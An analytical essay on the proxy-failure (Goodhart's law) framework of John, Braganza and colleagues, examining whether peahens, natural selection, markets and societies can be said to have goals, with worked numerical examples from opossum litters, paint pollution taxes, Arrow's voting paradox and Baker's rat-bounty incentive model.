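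When the parts of an organism don't share a goal, biologists sometimes attribute goals to the genes instead. Some flowering plants carry mitochondrial genes that stop them from making pollen. Mitochondria usually pass to the next generation through seeds, so losing the pollen doesn't reduce the spread of these genes. Male sterility makes sense as a goal of the genes, though hardly as a goal of the plant. Okasha allows this even though genes have no flexible behaviour and seek nothing. They only have effects that evolved because they helped the genes to spread.

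Biologists may disagree about who has the goal even in a well-studied case. Among red fire ants, workers with one version of a gene called Gp-9 behead queens that lack that version, apparently recognising them by smell. One can describe this as the gene eliminating its rival. Wilson asks why the ants themselves shouldn't count as the agents, since whole ants do the killing.

John and colleagues discuss "selfish" genetic elements, which get into more than their fair share of an organism's offspring. They say these elements hack the organism's proxy, reproduction, by going straight to the actual goal of transmitting genetic information. But an element that reaches the actual goal hasn't failed at it. Any failure is the organism's, or that of the other genes that lose out, so the example works as a case of proxy failure only if the analyst sets the top-level goal aside.

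The opossum race is a better example for John and colleagues, although Nonacs disputed it in a commentary on their paper. Nonacs pointed out that the same female is an agent as a newborn and a regulator as a mother. Winning a teat is worthless to a newborn that dies before it can breed, so selection should find the best balance between strong forearms and a healthy body, which in Nonacs's view is also what the mother wants.

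An example with invented survival rates, and the 18 newborns and 13 teats that Hartman observed, shows where this goes wrong. Suppose an ordinary newborn that gets a teat has a 90% chance of surviving to breed. Its chance at birth is then 13/18 × 0.9, or 0.65. A newborn with oversized forearms always gets a teat, but its poorer body cuts its later survival to 80%. Since 0.8 is more than 0.65, the forearms spread. Its siblings share about half its genes, but the forearms would spread even if we counted the harm to them at half value. The halved harm is 0.125, less than the gain of 0.15. Once every newborn has oversized forearms, none has an advantage in the race, and an average litter yields 13 × 0.8, or 10.4, breeding adults instead of 11.7. Selection has reached a balance, as Nonacs expected, but the mother is worse off. Her test now favors a trait that harms her offspring, which is proxy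 failure with the mother as the regulator.

The same numbers show why selection is a poor candidate for having a goal. Selection alone lowered average fitness, so if evolution had been trying to maximise fitness, it would have done worse by its own standard. Okasha reviewed the main attempts to prove that natural selection maximises fitness, including a theorem by Ronald Fisher, and concluded that no such general proof exists. According to Wilson, Okasha thinks that biologists who expect traits to be well adapted must justify that expectation with evidence in each case.

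### Haig's objection

Although David Haig wrote the 2020 paper on the proxy treadmill with McCoy, he denies in his commentary on John and colleagues that natural selection or the market is an intentional agent that plays games. Biologists recognise fitness after the fact, by counting who left descendants, and what worked in the past is an imperfect guide to what will work next. Haig adds that fitness is not a proxy for anything else.

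This removes the top of the hierarchy that John and colleagues describe. Fitness is not a proxy for anything, so there is no goal for it to diverge from. Nothing in evolution seeks the long-term survival of lineages. If that were the goal, fitness would be a bad proxy, since selection favours short-term genetic advantages even when they lead a lineage to extinction. Pernu, who was willing to call natural selection the most general controller of all, also concluded that it cannot undergo proxy failure.

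Haig accepts that the need to survive limits proxy failure inside organisms. The proxy cascade therefore still partly holds without a goal at the top, because a peacock whose tail is too heavy will die even if evolution has no goal. But part of the comparison with a company no longer holds, because managers who see revenue falling can step in before the firm collapses, whereas natural selection only removes animals that have already failed.

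The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has warned about this sort of slip. He thinks agential language helps in some contexts but tends to mislead people about the foundations of evolution, and that it's hard to stop using once one has started. Dennett replied that Godfrey-Smith had given no example of a biologist misled by such language. Veit (2021), in *Agential thinking*, agrees that so severe a verdict needs real cases and tries to supply some. Veit defines agential thinking as modelling something as making a choice to achieve a goal. A peahen at least chooses between males, but natural selection is what Veit calls a blind filtering of individuals that vary.

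### What a trait is for

Philosophers can speak of failure without assuming agents or goals. On *selected-effects* accounts, which Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed in the 1980s, the function of a trait is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but ancestral hearts spread because they pumped, so pumping is their function and the noise is a side effect. The sun warms the Earth but has no function, because no selection process produced it. Veit reports that philosophers of biology widely agree that such accounts make sense of a trait's purpose as more than a metaphor, but that most still think talk of agents making choices needs further justification.

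A heart that stops pumping has failed, although neither the heart nor evolution wanted anything. The same reasoning can apply to a peahen's preference for long tails. Suppose that females with this preference once left more descendants because long-tailed males were healthier and had healthier chicks. The preference then has the function of finding healthy fathers, and it fails at that function if sickly males later evolve a way to grow long tails. This standard comes from the history of the species, not from the observer, so a researcher who knew that history could say beforehand what would count as failure, as the test of exclusion requires.

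The selected-effects account of function cannot give evolution a goal. On that account, a thing has a function only if its ancestors spread because of some effect they had. Natural selection has no such ancestors, so, like the sun, it has effects but no function.

Whether a peahen's preference has the goal of finding healthy mates depends on how it evolved. Fry (2022), in *A reexamination of theoretical arguments that indirect selection on mate preference*, distinguishes several ways a preference can evolve: females may gain good genes for their offspring, they may gain something for themselves, or their senses may have evolved for an unrelated task. A female fish might like red males only because her ancestors ate red food. Her preference would then never have had the function of finding healthy mates, and a male who exploited it with a substitute pigment would not be making it fail at that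 function. Many biologists had come to think that selection through good genes is generally weak. Fry argues that theory can't settle this and that evidence is needed to determine the relative importance of these routes. To call substitute pigments a proxy failure, biologists would need to know why females began to prefer red, and they seldom do.

### Rules for choosing the goal

Jonathan Bartlett, of the Blyth Institute in Tulsa, made this complaint more generally in another commentary on John and colleagues. He welcomed their use of teleonomy but said they give no objective method for identifying a system's purposes, so an investigator may invent whatever purpose suits the case.

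Bartlett's proposed remedy comes from the philosophers Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich. On Bartlett's summary of their 2017 paper, we can objectively call a process goal-directed if reaching the goal takes energy from the system and helps to maintain the system's *causal closure*, which means that its parts keep one another going. For example, the heart pumps blood that feeds the lungs, and the lungs supply oxygen that the heart needs. Pumping is goal-directed in this sense because it uses the body's energy and helps to sustain the body. A thermostat's heating of a room is not, because it does nothing to maintain the thermostat.

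The criterion usefully excludes some things, but it does not fit the peahen very well. Choosing a mate takes energy but does little to keep her alive. Her choice would count as goal-directed only if the system maintaining itself were the whole line of peafowl, which includes the peacocks she is supposed to be regulating. Addiction fits better, because feeding and sleeping help to maintain a person and heavy drug use can disrupt both. Natural selection does not meet the criterion, because it has no body to maintain and no energy of its own to spend. However, Bartlett says only that the criterion identifies some goals, so a system that fails to meet it may still have goals.

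Gardner (2019), responding to Okasha's book, accepts that anyone who studies traits as solutions to a problem must specify who the agent is and what its goal is. The choice matters when an animal's interests conflict with those of its group. But Gardner says that evolutionary theory can guide the choice, so it needn't be ad hoc. For social behaviour, the usual answer is that an animal acts as if to maximise its *inclusive fitness*, which counts its own offspring and its effects on relatives' reproduction, with those effects weighted by how closely the relatives are related to it. The calculation about newborn opossums used this rule.

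Bartlett also objects to comparing chosen actions with selected traits. A person can choose an action before it has produced any benefit, because the person has a goal in mind, but natural selection can't favour a trait because it will be useful later. Selection can remove bad proxies and spread good ones that already exist, but it cannot create any, and Bartlett asks where proxies come from.

An official in Hanoi who anticipated rat farming could have refused to offer the bounty. Peahens can't anticipate problems in this way, and their taste changes only after females with a different taste happen to appear and leave more descendants. In reply, Braganza and colleagues asked about intermediate cases such as animal decisions and the immune system. The question is fair, because the dopamine bursts in their neural example strengthen an action after it has been rewarded. That makes habit formation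 closer to natural selection than to planning, so Bartlett's contrast separates the Hanoi case from the neural and peafowl cases more than it separates those two from each other.

Bartlett also thought that the target article gave selection too much credit and ignored a decade of work applying teleonomy to evolution itself, which Pittendrigh and Mayr had not done. Braganza and colleagues said they found the charge hard to understand, since they felt close to that literature and had discussed processes that belong to it, such as runaway sexual selection.

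### Runaway selection

Fisher, whose theorem Okasha examined, also proposed the best-known explanation of why a preference for extravagant ornaments can sustain itself. Females who like long tails mate with long-tailed males. Their chicks inherit genes for both, although only the sons grow the tail and only the daughters act on the preference. The two sets of genes therefore tend to occur together. *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating* describes this association as an inevitable result of choosy mating. Most biologists think the association is between separate genes, because the senses a female uses to judge a tail have little in common with whatever makes the tail grow.

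Once the genes for tail length and for females' preference are associated, selection on tails also changes the preference. Suppose that, after allowing for the harm long tails do to survival, the current preference favours tails 10 centimetres longer than average. One generation of selection lengthens the average tail by 2 centimetres and also raises the favoured length. If the favoured length rises by 1 centimetre, the gap shrinks to 9 and will eventually close. If it rises by 3, the gap widens to 11, the pressure for longer tails grows, and the process runs away. According to *Darwin Versus Wallace*, the outcome in Russell Lande and Mark Kirkpatrick's mathematical models depends on whether the genetic association between ornament and preference is larger than the genetic variation in the ornament. Only natural selection against extreme tails eventually stops a runaway.

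Whether the tail is a failed proxy depends on what one thinks the peahen's goal is. Suppose that a plain father's sons have an 80% chance of surviving to breed, and a long-tailed father's sons only 50%. If her goal is for her sons to survive, the long tail is a poor guide. But if most other peahens like long tails, a surviving long-tailed son might father six chicks and a plain one two. She can then expect 0.5 × 6 = 3 grandchicks from each long-tailed son and 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 from each plain one. If other peahens didn't care about tails and every surviving male fathered four chicks, the figures would be 2 and 3.2, and the plain father would be the better choice.

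Nonacs argued that a peahen's true goal is to produce more grandchildren than other peahens, so runaway selection is not a failure. Gardner's rule supports this, since number of descendants is the goal that evolutionary theory recommends. Nonacs also suggested that ornament and preference became linked because the ornament accurately predicts a good choice. This claim is weaker, because choosy mating itself creates the link, whether or not the choice is good.

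Braganza and colleagues called Nonacs's perspective completely valid but still thought it worth asking whether a signal reflects some underlying value or only feeds on itself. They imagine peafowl on a neighbouring island where a predator catches males with above-average tails, which prevents runaway selection. These birds waste less energy on display and have higher average fitness. The ornithologist Richard Prum gives a related real example, arguing that male club-winged manakins evolved modified wings that win mates but leave the species less able to survive. Braganza and colleagues admit that biologists are right to dispute the good of the population as a goal, but they use it to show that something can be good at one level and ruinous at another.

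| Goal that the observer names | Is the long tail a failed proxy? | Does the goal predict that peahens keep choosing long tails? |
|---|---|---|
| Sons that survive | Yes | No |
| Many grandchicks | No | Yes |
| A flock with high average fitness | Yes | No |

### Whether the choice of goal is harmless

Two observers can disagree about which goal a bird's tail is a proxy for and still agree on all the measurements. A field biologist can in principle count surviving sons or grandchicks and find out whether the tail still predicts either.

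The table's last column shows the problem. John and colleagues justify as-if goals by their usefulness, and a goal is useful if it predicts what the system does. A peahen who sought healthy sons would abandon long tails, but peahens in a runaway population don't. The goal of many grandchicks predicts their behaviour correctly, but relative to that goal there's no failure. So the intentional stance, which John and colleagues rely on to give the peahen a goal, supports the one goal under which their example isn't a proxy failure. They explain the tail's persistence as a first-mover disadvantage, like Princeton's when it tried to stop grade inflation. That explains the behaviour well, but only because it counts unattractive sons as a loss to the peahen, and so adopts Nonacs's goal. Princeton's case differs because the university can say it wanted informative grades all along.

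On the selected-effects account, a runaway might still count as proxy failure, depending on how it began. Fisher thought that females first preferred slightly longer tails because the males who had them enjoyed some other advantage. If so, the preference once had the function of finding such males, and the tail has become a worse guide to them. But a runaway can also start by chance. Prum argues that biologists should start by assuming the Lande–Kirkpatrick model, in which an ornament need not indicate anything except its own attractiveness. In that case the tail never indicated health, so it has not become a worse guide to it. Two populations of identical birds could differ only in this history. Some philosophers also hold that a trait's function depends on what has maintained it recently. If they are right, even the preference of Fisher's peahens now has the function of producing attractive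 sons.

Some biological examples are less fragile. John and colleagues cite a study of a spider whose males court females with an insect wrapped in silk. Some males wrap something inedible instead. Females still accept these males but end the mating sooner, which reduces the sperm that the male transfers. The female has lost a meal, and it's hard to name any plausible goal of hers that this serves. Her response also suggests that the deception matters to her. Cases like this, which count as proxy failure under different assumptions about the animal's goal, are better evidence than the peacock that proxy failure occurs in nature.

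Braganza and colleagues reject the idea of a single correct goal, and say that recognising as-if goals at many biological and social levels helps to explain how a whole system behaves. They had expected controversy and describe themselves as tiptoeing between Pernu, who wanted less talk of goals, and Bartlett, who wanted more. Their position is reasonable for describing a single system, provided the goals are named beforehand, but it is harder to defend in a theory that compares systems. If the analyst can pick survival for the peahen, wellbeing for the addict and fewer rats for the colonial government, the three cases will look alike partly because the analyst chose goals that made each of them a failure.

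They also leave open where as-if goals end and real ones begin. They draw on the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, who holds that people can form goals increasingly removed from survival and can examine their reasons for having them. That gives the human cases a source of goals that the peafowl lack, since the officials in Hanoi could have said what they wanted.

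## Whether markets and institutions have goals

The owners of a firm, like the officials in Hanoi, can say what they want. Tesla, for example, says it aims to speed up the world's move to sustainable energy. Nobody can state an aim for the car market as a whole. John and colleagues nevertheless include the market in their table of regulators. Its agents are companies, its proxies are profit and gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces), and its goal is prosperity and wellbeing. If nobody holds that goal, the market raises the same difficulty as the peahen.

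A firm's goal is usually on record. The American bank Wells Fargo gave its staff strong incentives to sell more products to existing customers, and some employees opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. An observer can call this a failure without a theory of as-if goals, because the managers could say that they had wanted customers to buy more. Owners may disagree with each other or with their managers, but a firm has procedures, such as a shareholder vote, for settling its goal.

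When John and colleagues discuss how markets discipline firms, they also take a firm's goal to be competitive success, whether or not anyone chose that goal. But a bookshop owner who accepts a loss every year to keep poetry in stock may be achieving their own aim until the shop closes, even though the shop has failed by the standard of competitive success.

### Two roles for the market

John and colleagues treat the market as a force that removes bad proxies from firms. They contrast this with an apocryphal Soviet factory. When the Central Committee rewarded the factory for the number of nails it produced, it made millions of flimsy, useless ones. When the committee rewarded weight instead, the factory made a single immense nail. A factory that had to sell its nails could not have survived this way, because nobody would have bought them.

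The nail story doesn't require the market to have a goal. The planners wanted usable nails and chose a poor measure, much as the officials in Hanoi did. In a market, buyers want usable nails and can see whether they got them. Many buyers, each with their own goal, discipline producers by no longer paying for products that don't serve it.

In a separate passage on social welfare, John and colleagues describe the market itself as a system of regulation. Buyers look for the seller who offers the most for the price, and sellers supply whoever pays the most, so each side regulates the other. A "secondary implication" is that profit works as a proxy for gains in welfare, because it steers resources to where they do the most good. The buyers and sellers have real goals, but none of them needs to aim at raising total welfare.

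Braganza's 2022 paper relies heavily on that goal. The threat of bankruptcy keeps a firm's internal proxies at least minimally informative, but whole economies and academic systems face no comparable selection. Braganza therefore argues that only the goals people set for these systems can hold their proxies in check. He concludes that the corruption of proxies probably matters far more for societies than for companies. If so, the framework depends most on a goal in the case of societies, where it is hardest to say whose goal it is.

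### When profit tracks welfare

The first welfare theorem in economics states that a competitive market in equilibrium is efficient, meaning that no feasible rearrangement of goods could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. Kenneth Arrow and Gerard Debreu proved its modern form in 1951.

To prove this, suppose that some rearrangement made one person better off and nobody worse off. That person's new goods would have to cost more than they could afford, or they would have bought them already. Everyone else's new goods would have to cost at least as much as what they had bought. At market prices, the new goods would therefore be worth more in total than what the economy had produced. But then some firm could have earned more by producing differently, which is impossible because in equilibrium every firm has already chosen its most profitable plan.

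The proof requires that buyers and sellers are too small to influence prices, that they know what they are buying, and that everything they care about has a price. Efficiency is also a weak standard. An economy in which one person owns almost everything can be efficient, since giving any of it to the others would make the owner worse off. John and colleagues describe the standard view as one in which everyone achieves their goals and total consumption tracks total welfare, which is far more than the theorem proves.

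An *externality*, an effect on people outside a transaction, breaks the condition that everything has a price. Suppose that many small workshops along a river make paint. The first tin is worth $120 to its buyer, and each further tin is worth $1 less. The first tin costs $40 to make, and each further tin costs $1 more. The market settles at 40 tins and a price of $80, because the 40th tin is worth about what it costs to make. The tins are worth about $800 more to buyers than they pay, and the workshops earn about $800 more than their costs. But the waste from each tin does $20 of damage to people who fish downstream, and no buyer or workshop pays for it.

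The last ten tins bring the buyers and workshops a combined gain of $100 but do $200 of damage. John and colleagues mention the standard remedy, a *Pigouvian tax*, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, which adds the cost of the damage to the price. The table shows the effect of a tax of $20 a tin, and what happens if the workshops then discover a process that saves them $20 a tin but raises the damage from $20 to $50.

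| | No tax | Tax of $20 a tin | Same tax, dirtier process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tins sold | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Price to buyers | $80 | $90 | $80 |
| Buyers' gain | $800 | $450 | $800 |
| Workshops' gain | $800 | $450 | $800 |
| Tax revenue | $0 | $600 | $800 |
| Damage to fishing | $800 | $600 | $2,000 |
| Total | $800 | $900 | $400 |

The tax cuts the workshops' profits by almost half while the total rises, so profit is a poor guide to welfare. In the terms of the 2024 response, this is an open failure, because the price of paint never included the damage to the river. The dirtier process adds a closed failure, because workshops adopt it for profit and profit then becomes a worse guide than before. The tax doesn't stop them because the government used the number of tins as its own proxy for pollution. A tax on the damage itself would charge $50 a tin for the new process and $20 for the old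 one. The new process would then cost workshops $10 a tin more than the old one, so they would not adopt it.

The last row of the table adds up different people's gains and losses as though a dollar were worth the same to each of them, a calculation that nobody in the market makes.

### An order without a purpose

The economist Friedrich Hayek denied that markets have goals. In a 1945 essay he described how, when tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people all over the world use less of it without needing to know the cause. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, published in the 1970s, he distinguished organisations, such as firms and armies, from spontaneous orders, such as markets. An organisation serves the ends of whoever directs it, while a spontaneous order arises when people follow common rules in pursuit of their own ends. Hayek thought "economy" a misleading word for a market order,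 because a household's economy has a single set of priorities, and he preferred "catallaxy", from a Greek word for exchange.

If Hayek is right, buyers and sellers use prices as information to reach their own goals, but the market itself does not aim at welfare, so profit cannot fail as its proxy for welfare. Hayek still thought markets were better than planning. He judged a social order by whether it gives a person picked at random the best possible chance of achieving whatever they want. A market can meet or miss that standard even if it does not aim to meet it.

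Haig argued in his commentary that the "tragedy of the commons", in which people ruin a shared resource, is "a predictable outcome" of relying on the invisible hand without regulation, and that calling it a market failure is a mistake. Suppose ten herders share a pasture. An extra cow earns its owner $100 but eats grass worth $300 to the group. The owner's share of that loss is $30, so adding the cow brings the owner $70 and leaves the group $200 worse off. All ten herders have the same reason to add cows.

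A predictable outcome can still be a failure. Engineers can predict that a rusting bridge will collapse, but the collapse is still a failure because people built the bridge to carry traffic. Haig's objection is strong for the open pasture, because nobody set it up to make the herders as rich as possible. It is weaker for regulated markets, which Haig grants have features of intentional design. If a legislature creates a market in pollution permits to cut emissions and emissions don't fall, the market has failed to do what its designers wanted.

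Braganza and colleagues rely more on design. In reply to Bartlett, they wrote that the rules of selection in markets are almost entirely socially constructed and "in a sense thus purely intentional". Legislators wrote patent law and bankruptcy law on purpose, but different people wrote such laws at different times and for different reasons, so the laws do not express a single intention.

Braganza and colleagues also argue, on teleonomic grounds, that a market will behave as if it pursued a goal such as maximising GDP, and that this goal may differ from those of the people in it. The table in the target article lists GDP as a proxy for wellbeing, but here GDP is the goal. This is because as-if goals have to predict behaviour, the same requirement that caused trouble for the peahen, and profit or output predicts what markets do better than wellbeing does. If the goal is profit or output, polluting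 the river is not a proxy failure. GDP is not an especially accurate as-if goal, though, since nothing about a market prevents people from choosing shorter hours over higher pay, which reduces GDP.

### Whether a society can have one goal

Perhaps the goal belongs to society, which uses the market to pursue it. Arrow showed in 1950 why a goal of that kind can be hard to define. Suppose that three residents rank the possible uses of a vacant site:

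| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Park | School | Clinic |
| Ben | School | Clinic | Park |
| Cleo | Clinic | Park | School |

Ann and Cleo prefer the park to the school, Ann and Ben prefer the school to the clinic, and Ben and Cleo prefer the clinic to the park. The majority's preferences are circular, although each resident's are consistent.

Arrow proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings always gives a consistent result while meeting three conditions: the group prefers one option to another whenever everyone does, its ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two, and no one person's ranking always prevails. This is a serious obstacle for the framework when the regulator is a whole society, because when John and colleagues argue for a single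 proxy, they assume a regulator that chooses consistently.

Arrow's theorem uses only rankings, so anyone willing to compare how much different people gain and lose can avoid its conclusion. The paint table is one such comparison, with every dollar counted equally. In some cases, we can identify a failure without comparing people. The tax costs the buyers and the workshops $350 each, saves the fishers $200 and brings in $600. The gains exceed the losses by $100, so suitable payments could leave everyone better off than without the tax. Governments seldom make all these payments, and when they don't, somebody has to decide whose losses matter more.

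Braganza defines the goal of a competitive system as "an arbitrary societal agreement" on what it should achieve. He treats the choice of goal as a political question that no quantitative measure can settle. The agreement can change, since people who criticise a proxy are often working out what they wanted from the system. For example, when scientists complain about results that nobody can replicate, they help to define what research is for. Braganza posits a goal mainly for a practical reason. Goodhart's law makes no sense without one, so researchers who decline to name a goal cannot notice when a proxy has drifted from it.

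Braganza also considers a more cynical view, that the goal is only a public justification for a system that serves its winners. Successful scientists, for example, largely decide what counts as good science, so people who do well on the proxy get to define it. He replies that we should treat the public justification as the goal. This helps with the test of exclusion, because people publish their justifications and an observer can look them up before examining the results. It works less well where people disagree about the justification. Some defend markets because they create prosperity, others because they protect individual freedom or because voluntary exchange seems fair. Evidence that profit has drifted from wellbeing would trouble the first group much more than the others.

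It seems simpler to regard welfare as a standard that people apply to markets. The figures in the paint example would stay the same, and the tax would still be a good idea for anyone who accepts the standard. The goal would belong to the voters and officials who decide whether to tax paint, so they would be the regulator. The comparison with Hanoi would then be looser than John and colleagues suggest. The officials there paid for tails because they wanted fewer rats, whereas people pay for paint because they want paint. Most of the feedback that shapes what firms do therefore comes from people who aren't pursuing the regulator's goal.

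### Goals that no measure captures

José-Miguel Fernández-Dols, a social psychologist at the Autonomous University of Madrid, argued that the problem often lies in the goal rather than the proxy. Doctors have standard tests for death, and checkmate is by definition a victory in chess. Goals such as justice and liberty have no such tests, and people have translated them into many standards, none of which captures the whole idea.

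Fernández-Dols thinks that institutions can survive for centuries on an illusion of success. He gives the example of mafiosi in films who sincerely observe Catholic rites. The rites don't make them saints, yet churches have lasted for thousands of years. He also sees a benefit in loose proxies, because they let people live with goals that would be inhuman if strictly enforced.

He interprets the Hanoi bounty in the same way, seeing the count of dead rats as one of many exploitative practices the French used in pursuing the impossible goal of an ideal France in Asia, not as a faulty proxy. He suggests that residents who gamed the bounty were keeping everyone happy under rules that nobody could fulfil.

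The historian Michael Vann's 2003 article, the target article's source for the story, supports part of this. The colonial government had rebuilt part of Hanoi as a showpiece of French modernity, with new sewers that mainly served the European quarter. The sewers gave rats an ideal home and a way into French houses, so the rat problem was partly a product of the larger project. Officials sent Vietnamese workers into the sewers to kill the rats. But Vann also describes a real fear of plague, which scientists had only recently linked to rats. The officials wanted fewer rats as well as a French city, and the bounty served neither aim.

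Fernández-Dols's claim about the residents is harder to confirm. The payment of one cent a tail is enough to explain the rat farms. If an illusion of success had sustained the scheme, it should have lasted longer, but the officials gave it up. His claim fits the colony better than the bounty, since French rule in Hanoi continued for about another half century.

Braganza and colleagues called the idea of self-sustaining proxies profound, but said that Braganza had made the point in 2022 and sociologists long before. They added that proxies in social systems often keep power structures in place. But they thought it went "decidedly too far" to blame the goals. A proxy can legitimise an institution and also approximate an ideal that nobody will fully reach. They wanted to find the proxies that provide only an illusion and improve them. They agreed that some goals, including a France in Vietnam,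 deserve to be abandoned.

Their answer is partly persuasive. People can recognise some failures without a complete measure of the goal. Judges who learn that their court has jailed an innocent person know it has failed at justice, even though nobody can say how much justice the legal system produces overall. However, the framework's central claim is about a widening gap between proxy and goal. Scattered cases of obvious failure show that a gap exists, but they may not show whether it is growing.

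### Whether purchases reveal what people want

The paint example assumed that a buyer who will pay $120 for a tin benefits by $120. Economists call the preferences that people show in their choices *revealed* preferences. Behavioural economists distinguish these from *normative* preferences, which represent a person's actual interests, perhaps as the person would see them after careful thought. John and colleagues had to separate the two to call addiction a failure. Identifying failures in markets requires the same distinction, because if the two kinds of preference were the same by definition, a product that sells well could not be bad for the people who buy it.

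On the informative view of advertising, which John and colleagues trace to Gary Becker and George Stigler, advertisements tell people about products without changing their tastes, so they serve consumers. On the persuasive view, advertisements can change what people want. John and colleagues count persuasive advertising as another case of proxy appropriation, alongside fast food. They also include "dark patterns", websites and apps that companies design to deceive or manipulate users.

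Sacco (2024), in *It's the biology, stupid! Proxy failures in economic decision making*, sharply criticizes revealed preferences. Companies now make "super-addictive" goods that exploit the brain's dopamine system, and many people see this as a legitimate response to consumers' choices, or even as an improvement in their welfare. Sacco thinks this view mistakenly treats utility as the goal. The body's implicit goal is survival and health, which it pursues by anticipating its needs and balancing many of them at once. Sacco therefore thinks economists should build their models on this kind of regulation, and prefers this to correcting people's decisions through paternalistic policies.

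Sacco is right that a sale is weak evidence of benefit when the product works by distorting the signal that guides the choice. But survival and health are odd goals to choose for people, who knowingly risk both to climb mountains or care for patients with infectious diseases. Sacco's own list of human motives includes meaning and autonomy, and John and colleagues had already warned against reducing human goals to biological fitness. Braganza and colleagues welcomed Sacco's programme but noted that it, like their own article, gives little detail on how to prevent harm from addictive products.

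The opposite worry is that critics of revealed preferences will substitute their own tastes for other people's. Some economists, such as Robert Sugden, doubt that people have true preferences hidden beneath their choices. Sugden criticizes the *nudge*, a change in how options appear that steers people without forbidding anything. In 2017 he asked whether people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles. In a 2022 working paper, Braganza asked instead whether people want to be nudged towards consumption, and in 2025 he published a paper on the aggregate consequences of such nudges.

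If a government can't know people's true preferences well enough to nudge them towards salad, a supermarket's sales figures can't show that customers truly wanted the sweets beside the till. Pushes that are each too small to notice can add up. Suppose every shop arranges its shelves so that customers spend 1% more than they otherwise would. No single purchase looks like a mistake, but total spending rises by 1%, and profits and GDP will probably rise with it. The customers may still have preferred to keep the money or work a little less.

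Braganza and colleagues connect this dispute to the older liberal idea that people can reflect on their goals and change them, an ability on which both democracy and economics depend. Economists represent the resulting goals as fixed preferences and don't ask where they came from. Studying where preferences come from requires evidence other than sales. Robertson and colleagues, who wrote about social media, propose an easily accessible button that lets users say they don't want to see a certain kind of content. If many people pressed it on posts they had just spent minutes reading, their stated and revealed preferences would differ measurably. The number of presses would also be a proxy, since people may reject a post because they are embarrassed to have enjoyed it, but a company would gain nothing by inflating the count.

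## Whether the mathematical models share a structure

The usual economic model of a distorted incentive starts with somebody who wants something and has to pay for an imperfect measure of it, so an economist can use it without deciding what markets are for. Researchers who model AI systems or the statistics of selection start from different assumptions. John and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't know how these models relate to each other, but several are simple enough to compare directly.

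### How much to pay for a rat tail

In George Baker's 2002 incentive model, a regulator cannot pay for the goal itself and must decide how strongly to reward a proxy. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, derives the main result for an agent who can put effort a₁ into one action and a₂ into another. This effort is worth f₁a₁ + f₂a₂, or f·a for short, to the regulator, and the measured output is g₁a₁ + g₂a₂, or g·a. So f describes what each action does for the goal, and g describes what it does for the proxy. Chance also affects both quantities, but it averages out because neither party in this version minds risk.

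The regulator pays a salary plus a bonus of b for each unit of measured output. Effort costs the agent ½(a₁² + a₂²), so each further unit of an action is harder than the one before. The best bonus follows in two steps:

1. An extra unit of action 1 earns the agent bg₁ and costs a₁, so the agent stops at a₁ = bg₁. The same reasoning gives a₂ = bg₂, and together a = bg.
2. The surplus is the value to the regulator minus the agent's effort cost. Putting a = bg into f·a − ½(a·a) gives b(f·g) − ½b²(g·g), which is largest when b = (f·g)/(g·g).

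The salary only divides the surplus, so both parties can gain from the bonus that makes the surplus largest. The dot product f·g is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The best bonus therefore falls as the angle between the proxy and the goal widens, and it reaches zero when they are at right angles.

In a simplified version of the Hanoi bounty, action 1 is catching rats in the city and action 2 is farming them. Each unit of either action yields one tail, so g = (1, 1). Only catching serves the goal, so f = (1, 0) and the best bonus is 0.5.

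| Bonus per tail | Catching | Farming | Tails | City rats removed | Effort cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 | −0.75 |

If officials could watch the residents and pay only for catching, they would get one unit of catching at an effort cost of 0.5, for a surplus of 0.5. The best bounty yields a surplus of 0.25.

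In this table, a higher bonus always removes more rats, with two tails for each rat removed. Beyond 0.5, the added effort cost exceeds the value of the additional rats removed. The bounty becomes useless only if farming does harm, for example because farmed rats escape into the city. Then f = (1, −1) and f·g is zero, so the best bonus is zero. A bonus of 0.5 would produce one tail, with half a rat caught and half a rat released, at an effort cost of 0.25.

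The result also depends on the salary. The Hanoi officials paid none and could hardly have charged residents a fee for taking part. If the government had counted only its own gain, that gain would have been the value of the rats removed, b, minus the 2b² paid in bonuses. This is largest at a bonus of 0.25 a tail, not 0.5.

Real jobs differ in how well the measure fits. In 1992 the American retailer Sears abolished a scheme that paid its car mechanics according to the profit on repairs, because mechanics had been persuading customers to buy repairs they didn't need. Piece rates worked well at a firm that installs car windscreens, where output rose. Gibbons attributes the difference to the windscreen job being narrow and easy to monitor. In the model, f and g almost coincide for that job.

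Baker's model gives each action its own separate cost, so paying for one action never draws effort away from another. This limits how well it fits the earlier classroom example, in which a teacher paid by marks gives up open discussion. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's original model, in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), had allowed for effort to shift between tasks by making the agent's cost depend on total effort or attention. Better pay for one task then always takes some attention from the rest.

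### Competition with inherited practices

Baker's agent has no rivals and makes one choice. The simulation in Braganza's 2022 paper adds competition and time. A hundred agents compete on a proxy, much as scientists compete on publications. Each has a talent, a level of effort e, and a *practice*, a way of working that others can learn. Braganza represents the practice as an angle θ, where a practice at 0° is aimed purely at the proxy. The goal lies at an angle γ from the proxy. The agent's work adds e·cos θ to the proxy and e·cos(γ − θ) to the goal.

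The standard setting is γ = 45°, so a practice aimed purely at the proxy still advances the goal by about 0.71 units per unit of effort. At 90° it has no effect on the goal, and beyond 90° it reduces progress toward the goal.

In each round, agents first adjust their effort by comparing their proxy output with a survival threshold that only the best performers exceed. Braganza defines the level of competition, c, as the share of agents below this threshold. Agents value wins and losses according to prospect theory, a psychological account of choice by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, so falling short of the threshold weighs 2.25 times as much as beating it by the same amount. In the selection step that follows, each loser has a 10% chance of leaving the system per round in the standard setting. A randomly chosen winner then trains a replacement, who inherits the winner's practice, with a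 small random change, but not the winner's talent.

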